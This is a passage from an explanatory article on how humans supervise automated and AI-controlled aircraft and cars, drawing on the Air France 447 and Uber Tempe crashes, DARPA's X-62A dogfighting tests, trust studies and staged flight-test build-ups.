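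Most participants in these laboratory experiments were not professional pilots, but experience does not seem to eliminate the problem. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots watched speed and altitude closely, but often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Some looked at the mode display without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

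This evidence suggests that a safety pilot on the X-62A is fairly well placed to notice a failure and act in time, because each run lasts minutes and watching the agent is the main job. A car owner who has driven for two years without seeing the system fail is poorly placed to do so. Air Force pilots may also end up closer to the car owner's position, since the longer-term plan is for them to manage a wider battle while an agent flies their jet.

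Bainbridge also expected operators to lose their manual skills through disuse, but the evidence only partly supports her. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a 747-400 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure. This matters for takeovers because understanding the situation and deciding what to do are already the slowest steps.

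Another of Bainbridge's ironies applies to the dogfight. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen. She concluded that the operator could judge only at a higher level whether what the computer was doing was acceptable. By that reasoning, a pilot can judge that the geometry looks wrong two miles out and disconnect the agent, but cannot judge whether its next pull on the stick is the right one.

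### Air France 447

A long time to act does not help a crew that has misunderstood the situation, as the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic after ice blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet while the captain was resting. About a second later, the pilot flying announced that he had the controls, which was a very quick takeover by the standards of the driving experiments.

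He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. French investigators concluded that the crew had never identified the stall.

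The stall warning became misleading. The flight computers rejected angle-of-attack data when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was deepest. When the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. A crew could easily have concluded from this that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

The investigators also found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They had been watching a calm cruise until the disconnection, and then had to fly the aircraft in a state they had never practised. Bainbridge had noted that operators in process plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an abrupt disconnection gives the pilot no such period.

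One accident is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and kept control, so crews can survive a sudden handover even when poorly prepared. Such a handover is probably more dangerous with the agents discussed here, which may be manoeuvring hard when they disconnect.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The safety driver at the wheel had plenty of warning in principle but almost none in practice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

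| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier path each time the class changed |
| 1.2 seconds | The software calculated that a collision was imminent and began a built-in one-second delay |
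| About 1 second | The safety driver looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and began to slow |
| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver turned the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph. At that speed, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs roughly 58 metres to stop, a distance the car would cover in about three seconds without braking. The safety driver looked up two seconds too late to stop. Investigators found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking towards a phone that was streaming a television programme. An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death, as the Tempe police concluded.

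But Uber had built a system that depended on her. Its engineers had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, assuming that the safety driver would handle real emergencies. The software did not alert her when it first detected an object it could not classify. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the rest. In the autumn before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one and given the remaining driver the job of logging events on a tablet.

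Uber's cars had cameras pointing at the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight and its failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors. In the earlier calculation, Uber had made the probability that the automatic limits would fail close to 1 for this hazard, and it had not measured the probability that the human would fail.

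### How DARPA measured pilots' trust

A safety pilot who trusts an agent too much looks away and notices problems late, while one who trusts it too little takes over needlessly. Glenn Taylor of the research company SoarTech made this precise in a 2022 presentation, using definitions by the researchers Okamura and Yamada. Let *P*_auto be the agent's real chance of succeeding at a task, *P*_trust the pilot's estimate of that chance, and *P*_man the pilot's own chance of succeeding by hand. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, gives two kinds of error:

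- **Over-trust:** *P*_trust > *P*_man > *P*_auto. The pilot leaves the task to an agent that is worse at it.
- **Under-trust:** *P*_trust < *P*_man < *P*_auto. The pilot takes over from an agent that is better.

Suppose an agent would handle a situation safely 95% of the time and the pilot 90%. A pilot who believes the agent's rate is 80% will take over, doubling the chance of an unsafe outcome from 5% to 10%. A pilot who believes it is 99% is also mistaken, but will correctly leave the agent in control.

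DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which supplied the X-62A's dogfighting agents, paid for attempts to measure human trust in AI during flight. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory did much of the work in two-seat L-29 jet trainers. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes how a safety pilot in the front seat flew manoeuvres generated by an AI, so that the AI seemed to be flying to the test subject in the back seat. Sensors recorded the subject's bodily responses and where their head and eyes were pointing. The subject also had to manage a simulated battle, and the researchers compared the time spent on this task with the time spent looking outside to check on the agent. They also logged the time between disengagements.

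With this arrangement, a research team can study trust in an agent long before it would let one fly. But the subjects were responding to manoeuvres that a human pilot flew, probably more smoothly than an agent would.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports results from nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. The study used disengagements, how often the pilot checked the agent, and mental workload as signs of trust, and validated them against conventional trust ratings. It left for later work whether a given level of trust was appropriate. That is a large gap, because a pilot who rarely checks the agent may have judged it correctly or may have become complacent, and the eye tracker records the same thing in both cases.

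Disengagements are ambiguous too. Sue Halpern visited the Iowa laboratory for a New Yorker article, which Low (2022) reposted in *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*. In a simulator version of the experiment, some fights were set up to put the pilot in danger and others to let him win. One pilot stopped a fight in which the agent was doing well, saying he wanted to find his limits with the AI. A student who had helped design the experiment told him that he had "completely violated the construct" and that a future pilot would have to learn not to do this. His reason was sensible, though, since seeing what happens near the edge is one way to learn when to trust an agent. Another pilot, who had recently ejected from an aircraft, was deeply suspicious of the AI throughout.

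Trust may also fall much faster than it rises. Hobbs and Li write that people generally start by assuming that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after a mistake. Pilots may start with less trust. Ryan Hefron, ACE's programme manager, told Halpern that test pilots remained wary of Auto GCAS for years after its early false alarms.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed about 200 hours of Canadian tests in which a small aeroplane taxied, took off, cruised and landed by itself, with a safety pilot or remote supervision. Two pilots and three engineers later watched the recordings and drew curves of how much they had trusted the system and how much trust each moment required. The curves rely on memory and video, so they are weak evidence of what the crews felt. The pilots sometimes took over on the ground because the aircraft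 taxied too slowly for them. The recordings also show the safety pilot's hand, which hovered over the disengage switch during take-off and moved away in cruise, where the system flew more precisely than the pilots did. The hand positions suggest that pilots shorten their own takeover time when they expect trouble, which would not help with a failure in a quiet phase of flight.

ACE's more recent work aims to change where pilots look. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports an experiment, partly funded by ACE, in which pilots did combat tasks during live manoeuvres, again with agents that only appeared to be flying. With a system that guided the pilots' attention, their task performance and trust went up and their workload went down. These results don't show how quickly a pilot could step in when an agent fails, and higher trust is an improvement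 only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

Less has been published about other parts of the programme. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentioned a simulator event on trust in January 2023 and trust flights planned in the X-62A later that year. According to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner to prepare future test leaders* (2024), the L-29s also spent 30 days at Edwards for a trust project called Have Fortitude. Results from the X-62A trust flights do not appear to be public.

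### What the remedies achieve

Cameras that watch the driver's eyes work well against fatigue. *The Relative Importance of Real-Time In-Cab and External Feedback in Managing Fatigue* (Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studied commercial drivers whose vehicles had such cameras. Fatigue events, such as long eye closures, fell by about 66% when the system alerted the driver, and by about 95% when it also told the driver's company. This extra effect is relevant to Uber, which had the cameras but seldom used them.

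Monitoring helps less when drivers are awake but expect the car to cope. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 drivers still crashed. Drivers also adapt to the monitoring. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Together they set off 3,858 attention warnings, and they gradually learned to respond just in time to stop the warnings from escalating.

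**Training with unexpected failures.** Pilots practise emergencies regularly, but often in a form they expect. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots responded correctly and consistently to stalls, wind shear and engine failures presented as in their usual training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly.

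In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) had ten pilots practise with unpredictable, varied scenarios and ten with predictable ones. The first group did better in a later surprise test. The sample was small, though, and because the test came soon after the training, it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. Bainbridge had pointed out that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice on the job. If an agent fails once in 1,000 hours, a safety pilot will have to get nearly all their experience of failure in a simulator.

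Drivers in a study by Gold and colleagues made better decisions when they had two more seconds of warning. In a dogfight, the equivalent is to show the pilot what the agent is about to do. Phil Chu, a scientific adviser to ACE, told Halpern that a four-second preview would be "a very long time". Two aircraft closing at 1,200 mph cover about 7,000 feet in four seconds.

Taylor's team tried several displays in a virtual-reality cockpit. Pilots found it useful to see whether the agent was winning or losing its position, though some wanted this indicator only when the agent was on the defensive. An estimate of the chance of winning within 30 seconds was hard to compute reliably. The agents also revised their assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed people can follow. This limits previews, because an agent whose assessments keep changing has no reliable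 four-second plan to show. A preview also cannot reveal an error the agent has not detected. Uber's software gave no early warning about Herzberg because it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

**Two-person crews.** A second person helps less than expected if both are watching the same thing. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared pairs with individuals in a simulated flying task. The pairs were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged and to follow a wrong instruction from it. Training about over-reliance led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they still missed the unflagged problems. Air France 447 crashed even though it had two pilots in their seats and later a third in the cockpit.

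If each person failed independently one time in ten, two would both fail one time in a hundred. Skitka and colleagues' result suggests that their failures are far from independent, because both people trust the same automation and see the same displays. Giving them different jobs should help more than having both do the same one. One can watch the road or nearby aircraft while the second handles the software and the test plan, so that the person watching doesn't have to look down at a tablet. Uber returned to two-person crews after the crash and began monitoring its drivers in real time.

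## How a flight test programme builds up to AI control

A test team can decide how much it asks of the safety pilot by choosing what the agent will fly, in what order, and how much height and distance the pilot will have if a run goes wrong. The usual method is a build-up, in which the team starts with the least dangerous condition and moves on only when the results match its predictions.

### From a trained agent to a first flight

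A newly trained agent has flown only in a simulator. The team replaces the simulated parts with real ones a few at a time, so that if something goes wrong, there are few new parts to check. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology have published an unusually clear account of this process for a learned controller they flew on a Cessna Citation business jet. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) covers the steps up to the first flight. The last two rows of the table come from the fighter programmes.

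| Step | What is real | What is still simulated | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Only the design of the controller | Everything else | A controller that cannot do its job |
| Software in the loop | The code that will fly | The aircraft and the timing | Mistakes in turning the design into code |
| Hardware in the loop | The code running in real time, with its switches, recorder and live data feed | The aircraft | Calculations that take too long |
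| Ground test | The aircraft, its sensors and its control surfaces | The flight itself | A sensor connected to the wrong input, or a control that moves the wrong way |
| Flight against a simulated opponent | The aircraft in real air | The other aircraft | Behaviour that worked only because the simulator was wrong |
| Flight against a real aircraft | Both aircraft | The weapons | Trouble with an opponent who makes unexpected choices |

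On the ground, the Citation team watched the sensor readings and sent dummy commands to the control surfaces. These checks can catch errors such as a reversed sign, which is easy to correct in a hangar but could kill the crew in flight.

Reviewers from outside the project usually check each hazard in the plan before the first flight. They rate each test by how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, after allowing for the precautions. William Gray's "low risk" label for the X-62A flights was a rating of this kind. Because such a rating depends on the precautions, a team that dropped one would need a new rating.

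The team then flies its test points from least to most dangerous. Suppose it eventually wants an agent to pass as close as 2,000 feet to another aircraft, and begins with a minimum distance of 5,000 feet. The simulator predicts a closest approach of 5,500 feet, but the aircraft comes within 5,100 feet. The flight was safe, but the prediction was wrong by 400 feet. The team should find out why before it lowers the minimum, because an error of that size would matter much more at 2,000 feet.

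Everyone also agrees before take-off on what will end a run. In US Air Force tests, anyone taking part can call "knock it off" over the radio, and all the aircraft then stop manoeuvring. An agent that receives only flight data does not receive the call, so the safety pilot has to disconnect it. The pilot also needs to know how the test is going without searching for the information. At a Flight Test Safety Committee talk on using optionally piloted aircraft to reduce the risk of testing uncrewed ones, the host singled out coordination within the test team and the instrumentation display in front of the pilot.

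After landing, engineers compare the recorded data with the predictions. They then decide whether to go on, repeat the test point or return to an easier one.

### Simulated dogfights in 2020

According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), DARPA's ACE programme started with dogfighting because human pilots have to master it before they move on to missions such as escorting other aircraft. The AlphaDogfight Trials took place in August 2020 in an F-16 simulator. Beforehand, the teams practised against each other's agents, expert fighter pilots, and agents that DARPA supplied, one of which behaved rather like a cruise missile.

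A company called Heron Systems won, and its agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The second-place agent, which switched between several policies trained for different parts of a fight, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

According to Defense News, the engineers had not yet trained these agents to follow combat training rules or to avoid breaking the aircraft. Heron's agent relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force bans in training because of the risk of collision. The results were good evidence that reinforcement learning could produce a skilled opponent in a simulator, but the agents were not ready to fly near other aircraft.

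### The first AI flights, December 2022

DARPA had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft next, but it went straight to the X-62A and estimated that doing so saved a year or more. The decision was defensible because the X-62A's safety trips were older and better proven than anything a new small aircraft would have carried. Still, it removed a step in which a crash would probably have destroyed only a small aircraft, and it put people on board from the first flight.

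The team made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. ACE's agents, from four developers, flew dogfights, while agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations programme (AACO) flew engagements at longer range. All the opponents were simulated, so an agent that misjudged the distance could not hit one. The crews varied the starting positions, the opponents and the simulated weapons. According to I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power*, agents flew the jet for more than 17 hours that month, which must be the total for several flights.

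Engineers could replace one programme's agent with the other's in minutes. They also used data from one flight to update an agent and fly it again within hours, and an AACO official said the safety trips made this possible.

The agents did not behave exactly as they had in simulation. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, ACE's programme manager, said in 2024 that gaps remained between simulated and real tests (Defense One, *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024). He doesn't seem to have said publicly what they were. An engineer would first suspect delays between command and response, the changing weight of the fuel, and wind. The cause matters because a delay can make an agent overcorrect near a limit, whereas a small error in fuel weight might only make it slightly less efficient.

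The problem the agents had to solve was also fairly narrow. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that one ACE team went from training a new type of network to live flight within six months, and that the programme fixed in advance what the agents would observe, what they could command, their task and the training method. Fixing these makes it easier to compare agents and to find the cause of unexpected behaviour. The paper, by an Air Force test pilot, also lists what the X-62A lacked at the time, including real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents.

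Later work tried to measure the mismatch in flight. In Have Remy, the missile-evasion project, students at the Test Pilot School chose the scenario, helped shape the agent's training, and flew it through more than 100 test points. They also gave feedback on algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behavior in flight matches its behavior in simulation. A monitor that works well could automate the comparison that a build-up depends on, and perhaps warn the crew before an agent reaches a limit. Lockheed Martin said its engineers could correct and test updates within hours. But The Aviationist (2026) could not tell whether the team had gone through the cycle of training and flying many times or only once, and the company published no figures for the mismatch.

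### Making the agents follow pilots' rules

Before the live dogfights, the engineers taught the agents not to overload the aircraft, a restraint the 2020 agents lacked. They moved to flights against a real opponent only when the agents were routinely safe in simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Pentagon's longer list of requirements covered the flight envelope, collisions with the ground and other aircraft, combat training rules, the zones in which a weapon can be used, and a clear line of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*.

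Pentagon officials said the team had "pioneered new methods" for training and testing agents on these requirements, but the public accounts do not describe them. One obvious method is to lower the reward whenever an agent breaks a rule in simulation, which makes violations rarer without ruling them out. Another is to put a filter between the agent and the controls, which works even when the agent has learned the rule badly. The difference is important to someone reviewing the programme, because an agent that has learned to stay 500 feet from other aircraft may break that rule in an unfamiliar position or after retraining, while a filter fails mainly when its measurements or its model of the aircraft are wrong.

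Col. James Valpiani, then the Test Pilot School's commandant, told reporters that trust in ACE ultimately meant complying with these well-codified norms while still achieving the aims of the fight. This definition is useful because a team can check after each flight whether the agent met it, and because it lets an agent fly strangely as long as it follows the rules. Its weakness is that the rules were written for people. A rule about which side to pass on assumes that pilots won't do things too foolish to need a rule, but an agent might.

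The team reported no violations of the training rules in the 2022–2023 campaign, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. This is encouraging, but the agents did not achieve it alone, because the opponent in the live dogfights was a trained pilot who followed the same rules and could turn away if the aircraft got too close.

### Against a crewed F-16, September 2023

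The X-62A first fought a crewed F-16 over two weeks in September 2023. The agents flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Some runs started with the X-62A at a disadvantage.

The team gave the agent responsibility for separation gradually, and left the cases in which the safety pilot could help least until last. When the agent defends, the human pilot is behind it and decides how close to come. When the agent attacks, it closes the distance, but both aircraft are often going in roughly the same direction, so the gap shrinks fairly slowly. When the aircraft meet head-on, their speeds add, and neither pilot has long to correct a mistake.

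The team made more than 100,000 lines of software changes over three test windows and reprogrammed the agents almost daily. Valpiani said that engineers had uploaded changes while the jet waited near the runway, and that crews had switched between versions of an agent in the air.

That speed weakens the build-up in one respect, because the version of an agent that passed the easy test may not be the one flown in the hard test. The new version may be better on average but worse in one manoeuvre. A cautious team would make each new version repeat a few of the earlier test points. The public accounts do not show whether the ACE team did this.

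The number of flights is uncertain. The Air Force, DARPA and most news reports count 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, including the dogfights, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the 21 flights came before the dogfights. The official count is more likely to be right, though it is unclear how many of the 12 December 2022 flights it includes, because AACO shared them.

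### Whether the safety pilots took over, and who won

Kohler, writing for the test wing at Edwards, stated that pilots did not have to activate the safety switch "at any point during the dogfights". Defense News reported that the two pilots on board never had to take over, and Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed a similar statement to Hefron about the flights leading up to the dogfights. These reports make it likely that no safety pilot stepped in during the whole campaign, though the Air Force's own article supports this only for the dogfights.

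None of these statements covers the automatic limits. A safety trip disconnects the agent automatically, so a campaign could have dozens of trips and no pilot takeovers. The Air Force has not announced the number of trips, which would show how often agents reached the limits the team had set. Gray's description of how a trip feels suggests that he had experienced some, though he may have been recalling flights with other controllers.

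Official accounts can also be imprecise. In May 2024 an agent flew the X-62A with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in the front seat. The U.S. Air Force's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* states that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls "throughout the entire test flight". Crews normally take off by hand, so this probably means during the test points. The article also calls the opponent a "simulated threat", but Copp, who was there, reported a second F-16 with a human pilot, which was presumably playing the enemy.

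Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reported that officials refused to give the win–loss record of the 2023 dogfights, citing national security. Hefron said the question missed the point because the aim was to show that the team could test agents safely in air combat.

Some favourable reports have come out anyway. In December 2023 Kendall said that in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed combat "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". Copp reported in 2024 that about two dozen AI dogfight flights had followed the first, and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems, told TWZ that its fighter agent won 99.9% of engagements. He did not describe the conditions, and the figure may come mostly from simulation.

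So the agents probably won at least some fights, and perhaps most. A ratio would mean little without the starting positions and rules of each run. It would also matter how the agent knew where its opponent was, because an agent that receives the position electronically never loses track of it, whereas a pilot has to keep looking over a shoulder under heavy load.

For judging safety, the missing score would be less useful than other missing information: how close the aircraft came compared with the simulator's predictions, how often a trip or filter acted, and how many agents the team rejected before flight.

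### Live sensors and operator-set limits, April 2026

In HAVE HEAT, one of two X-62A projects in April 2026, an agent intercepted a crewed T-38 jet trainer using data from a real sensor, a Lockheed Martin pod on the X-62A that detects the heat of other aircraft. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights. A spokesman for the Edwards test wing said that human operators had locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights, but the AI did so itself in HAVE HEAT (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*).

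An intercept, or getting into position to attack or inspect another aircraft, usually involves gentler flying than a dogfight. In that sense the team made the flying easier when it made sensing harder, which is good build-up practice. Real infrared data has problems that a simulated target may not have. The target can disappear behind cloud or against a warm background, and a single infrared sensor measures direction much better than distance.

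A reviewer would want to know how the X-62A kept its distance from the T-38. If the collision limits used the same infrared track as the agent, one bad track could cause errors in both, whereas position reports radioed from the T-38 would have given the limits an independent source. The announcements do not make clear which source the limits used. Lockheed Martin called the intercepts successful but did not say how many the agent had attempted or whether the T-38 tried to escape.

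The other project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. The X-62A's safety trips protect the aircraft and stay the same from one test to the next, but a user might set a boundary or height limit for each day's task and could enter it incorrectly. Good software would have to reject a floor above the aircraft's current height, for example, or at least prompt the user to confirm it.

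The project also put an agent from an outside company on the aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) describes the agent as the means of evaluating the new limits, while the Air Force's statement lists the agent and the limits separately. Singletary and colleagues had tested their filter on this aircraft only with a human at the controls, so HAVE HOLIDAYS went further if the agent did push against the limits. The Air Force did not report the number of test points or whether the limits ever took effect.

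The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that the Air Force revealed both projects only on 4 August. The next step is to install a radar, which the test wing expects to finish by the end of 2026, with some limited flights. More elaborate tests should resume in early 2027.

### VENOM: AI control on ordinary F-16s

The X-62A is a single aircraft with unusual equipment. The VENOM programme, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, converts standard F-16s so that agents can fly them too, and TWZ reported in 2024 that the Air Force was converting six. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* describes the X-62A as a developmental "sandbox" that complements VENOM's tests, which take place in more operational settings.

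The VENOM team began simulations in 2024 and spent months testing the engines, the new equipment and the other systems on the ground. Pilots first flew the converted aircraft in June 2026, to check that it worked safely with the additions. An agent took control in July, according to *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights* (2026), from DVIDS, the US military's media service. Flying the modified jet by hand first let the pilots look for problems such as wiring faults before they had to learn how an agent behaved.

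The pilot uses a switch to move between human and AI control, and the conversion kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged. Like the decision to keep the X-62A's safety trips, this keeps a system with a long record underneath the new one. After the pilot switches the agent off, the jet should fly like any other F-16.

VENOM has less protection in other respects, as far as the public accounts show. In their July announcements, neither DARPA nor the Air Force described an equivalent of the X-62A's reduced flight envelope and safety trips, though the F-16's own computer still limits load and angle of attack. DVIDS describes a test pilot flying solo, so nobody else on board can run the test plan while the pilot watches the agent. People in a control room can do some of that work, but only the pilot can reach the switch.

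The X-62A's record therefore supports VENOM only in part. It is evidence that agents can fly an F-16 and test crews can manage them. VENOM's connection to the controls is new, so its team must itself show that the switch works at high load and in unusual attitudes. DARPA (2026) plans to use the fleet to test several agents in multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Valpiani, who had moved to DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how trustworthy combat AI would be in war.

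Sikorsky, working with DARPA, fitted a Black Hawk helicopter with a cockpit switch for flying with two pilots, one or none. Pilots began flying it in 2019, and in February 2022 it flew for 30 minutes with nobody on board. On that flight, it avoided simulated city buildings over open country, much as the X-62A's first agents had fought simulated opponents. Its autonomy software relied mostly on conventional planning methods instead of reinforcement learning, so engineers could inspect it more directly than a learned agent.

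### Sweden's Gripen E and Centaur

Saab announced that its Gripen E fighter made three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025 with Centaur, an AI agent developed by the German company Helsing. Centaur flew manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off the data from outside command and control, according to EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025), which carried Saab's statement.

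The sources differ on whether the AI controlled a real aircraft. Saab wrote that a Gripen E "gave control to Centaur" during flights. But Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) reported that the first two flights took place in a simulator, and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands.

Saab ran the flights, so its account of them is more likely to be right. Shephard may have confused a simulated opponent with a simulated aircraft. If the first two flights were real but the enemy was not, the sequence would match the X-62A's. The disagreement about the pilot matters more for safety. If the pilot carried out Centaur's instructions, the pilot was in the loop and could reject a bad command by doing nothing, but if Centaur moved the controls, the pilot was on the loop and would have needed an override to stop one.

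Under the second reading, Centaur would be closer to an adviser. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that DLR and its partners tested such an AI assistant in May 2025, on four flights of a light aircraft with simulated emergencies. Letting an AI advise before it controls the aircraft is a sensible build-up step, but it gives little evidence about how quickly the pilot could take control from it.

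Saab said it needed neither an experimental aircraft nor a military test range, because the Gripen E can accept new software without major changes. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that preparation took six months. A Helsing executive said the agent had gained the equivalent of about 50 pilot years of flying within hours in simulation. An agent trained this way also learns the simulator's errors. Long-range combat is a safer first test than a dogfight, because the aircraft need not come close to each other.

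### The Citation flights, failures included

The DLR and Delft controller belongs to an older line of research on controllers that adapt to the aircraft in flight. NASA tried an adaptive controller on the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s. In 1967, oscillations in that system hindered an X-15's recovery from a dive, and the plane broke up, killing its pilot. Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew a controller with a neural network that kept learning in flight. It behaved unpredictably in unexpected conditions and after simulated faults, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026). NASA then began a project on simpler adaptive controls that would be easier to verify.

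In the FAA's terms, these are learning systems, whereas engineers normally freeze an agent like the X-62A's before it flies. The Citation's controller started each trial with no knowledge of the aircraft. For about 20 seconds, the computer moved the controls in a set pattern and estimated how the jet responded. It then used reinforcement learning to improve its control rule and tried to follow a series of computer-generated commands for pitch or roll rate. The controller worked on only one axis at a time.

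The pilots' airspace and the limits of the equipment restricted how long a test could last, but the controller needed a minimum time to learn. The researchers estimated that minimum from desktop simulations and hardware-in-the-loop tests, and sometimes found in flight that they had allowed too little time.

Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, list all 21 trials, flown in November 2022 and August 2023, and mark five as failures. In two, the controller had estimated the aircraft's response with the wrong sign, and in one of these its commands were reversed. In two others, the jet drifted away from level flight. In the fifth, a roll trial, the response oscillated and the controller predicted the aircraft's motion badly.

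| Method | Trials | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Learn first, then fix the controller and test it | 10 | 5 |
| Keep learning throughout the trial | 11 | 0 |

The first three roll trials all failed. After the researchers changed the method, all eight remaining roll trials succeeded, including one with the landing gear down and two with the flaps out. Because they published the failures, readers can see what went wrong and that the change probably helped. The researchers had also gained experience and improved other details by then, so the new method may not be the only reason the later trials succeeded.

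The list also shows that the team graded generously. The first trial counts as a success even though the response oscillated and the third trial is described as the "first success". The team did not test 4 of its 15 design requirements, including turbulence and engine failure. The research was mainly about coping with failures, and lowering the flaps is only a mild substitute for losing an engine. The response already oscillated slightly with the flaps at 40 degrees, the largest setting tested.

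The Citation programme looks less impressive than the fighter programmes partly because its failures are visible. Nobody outside the X-62A team can tell whether 27 intercepts came from 27 attempts or from 60. Test announcements come mainly from organisations with a product to sell or a budget to defend, so the public is more likely to hear about successful tests than disappointing ones. Outsiders therefore cannot use the X-62A team's published results to estimate how often an agent needs to be stopped. This does not mean that the team is hiding an accident, and independent journalists have seen at least one of its flights.

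Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy would benefit from knowing which manoeuvres an agent prefers and which opponents it loses to. An enemy would learn much less from the number of safety trips per flight hour, with a one-line cause for each trip, or from the number of retrained agents that failed a test point their predecessors had passed.

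## What staged trials can prove, and when the human is removed

In a staged trial, the developer expands the operating area or conditions, or removes the human backup, in steps. Each step has its own entry conditions, which usually include a period of operation without an accident. Unless that period is very long, it proves less about safety than most people would expect.

### The 95% bound after a clean run

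Suppose a vehicle has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and one trial has no effect on the next. It gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

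*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The same rule applies to hours. A vehicle that fails at a steady rate *r* per hour has probability e^(−*rt*) of running for *t* hours without failing. This probability is 5% when *r* ≈ 3/*t*.

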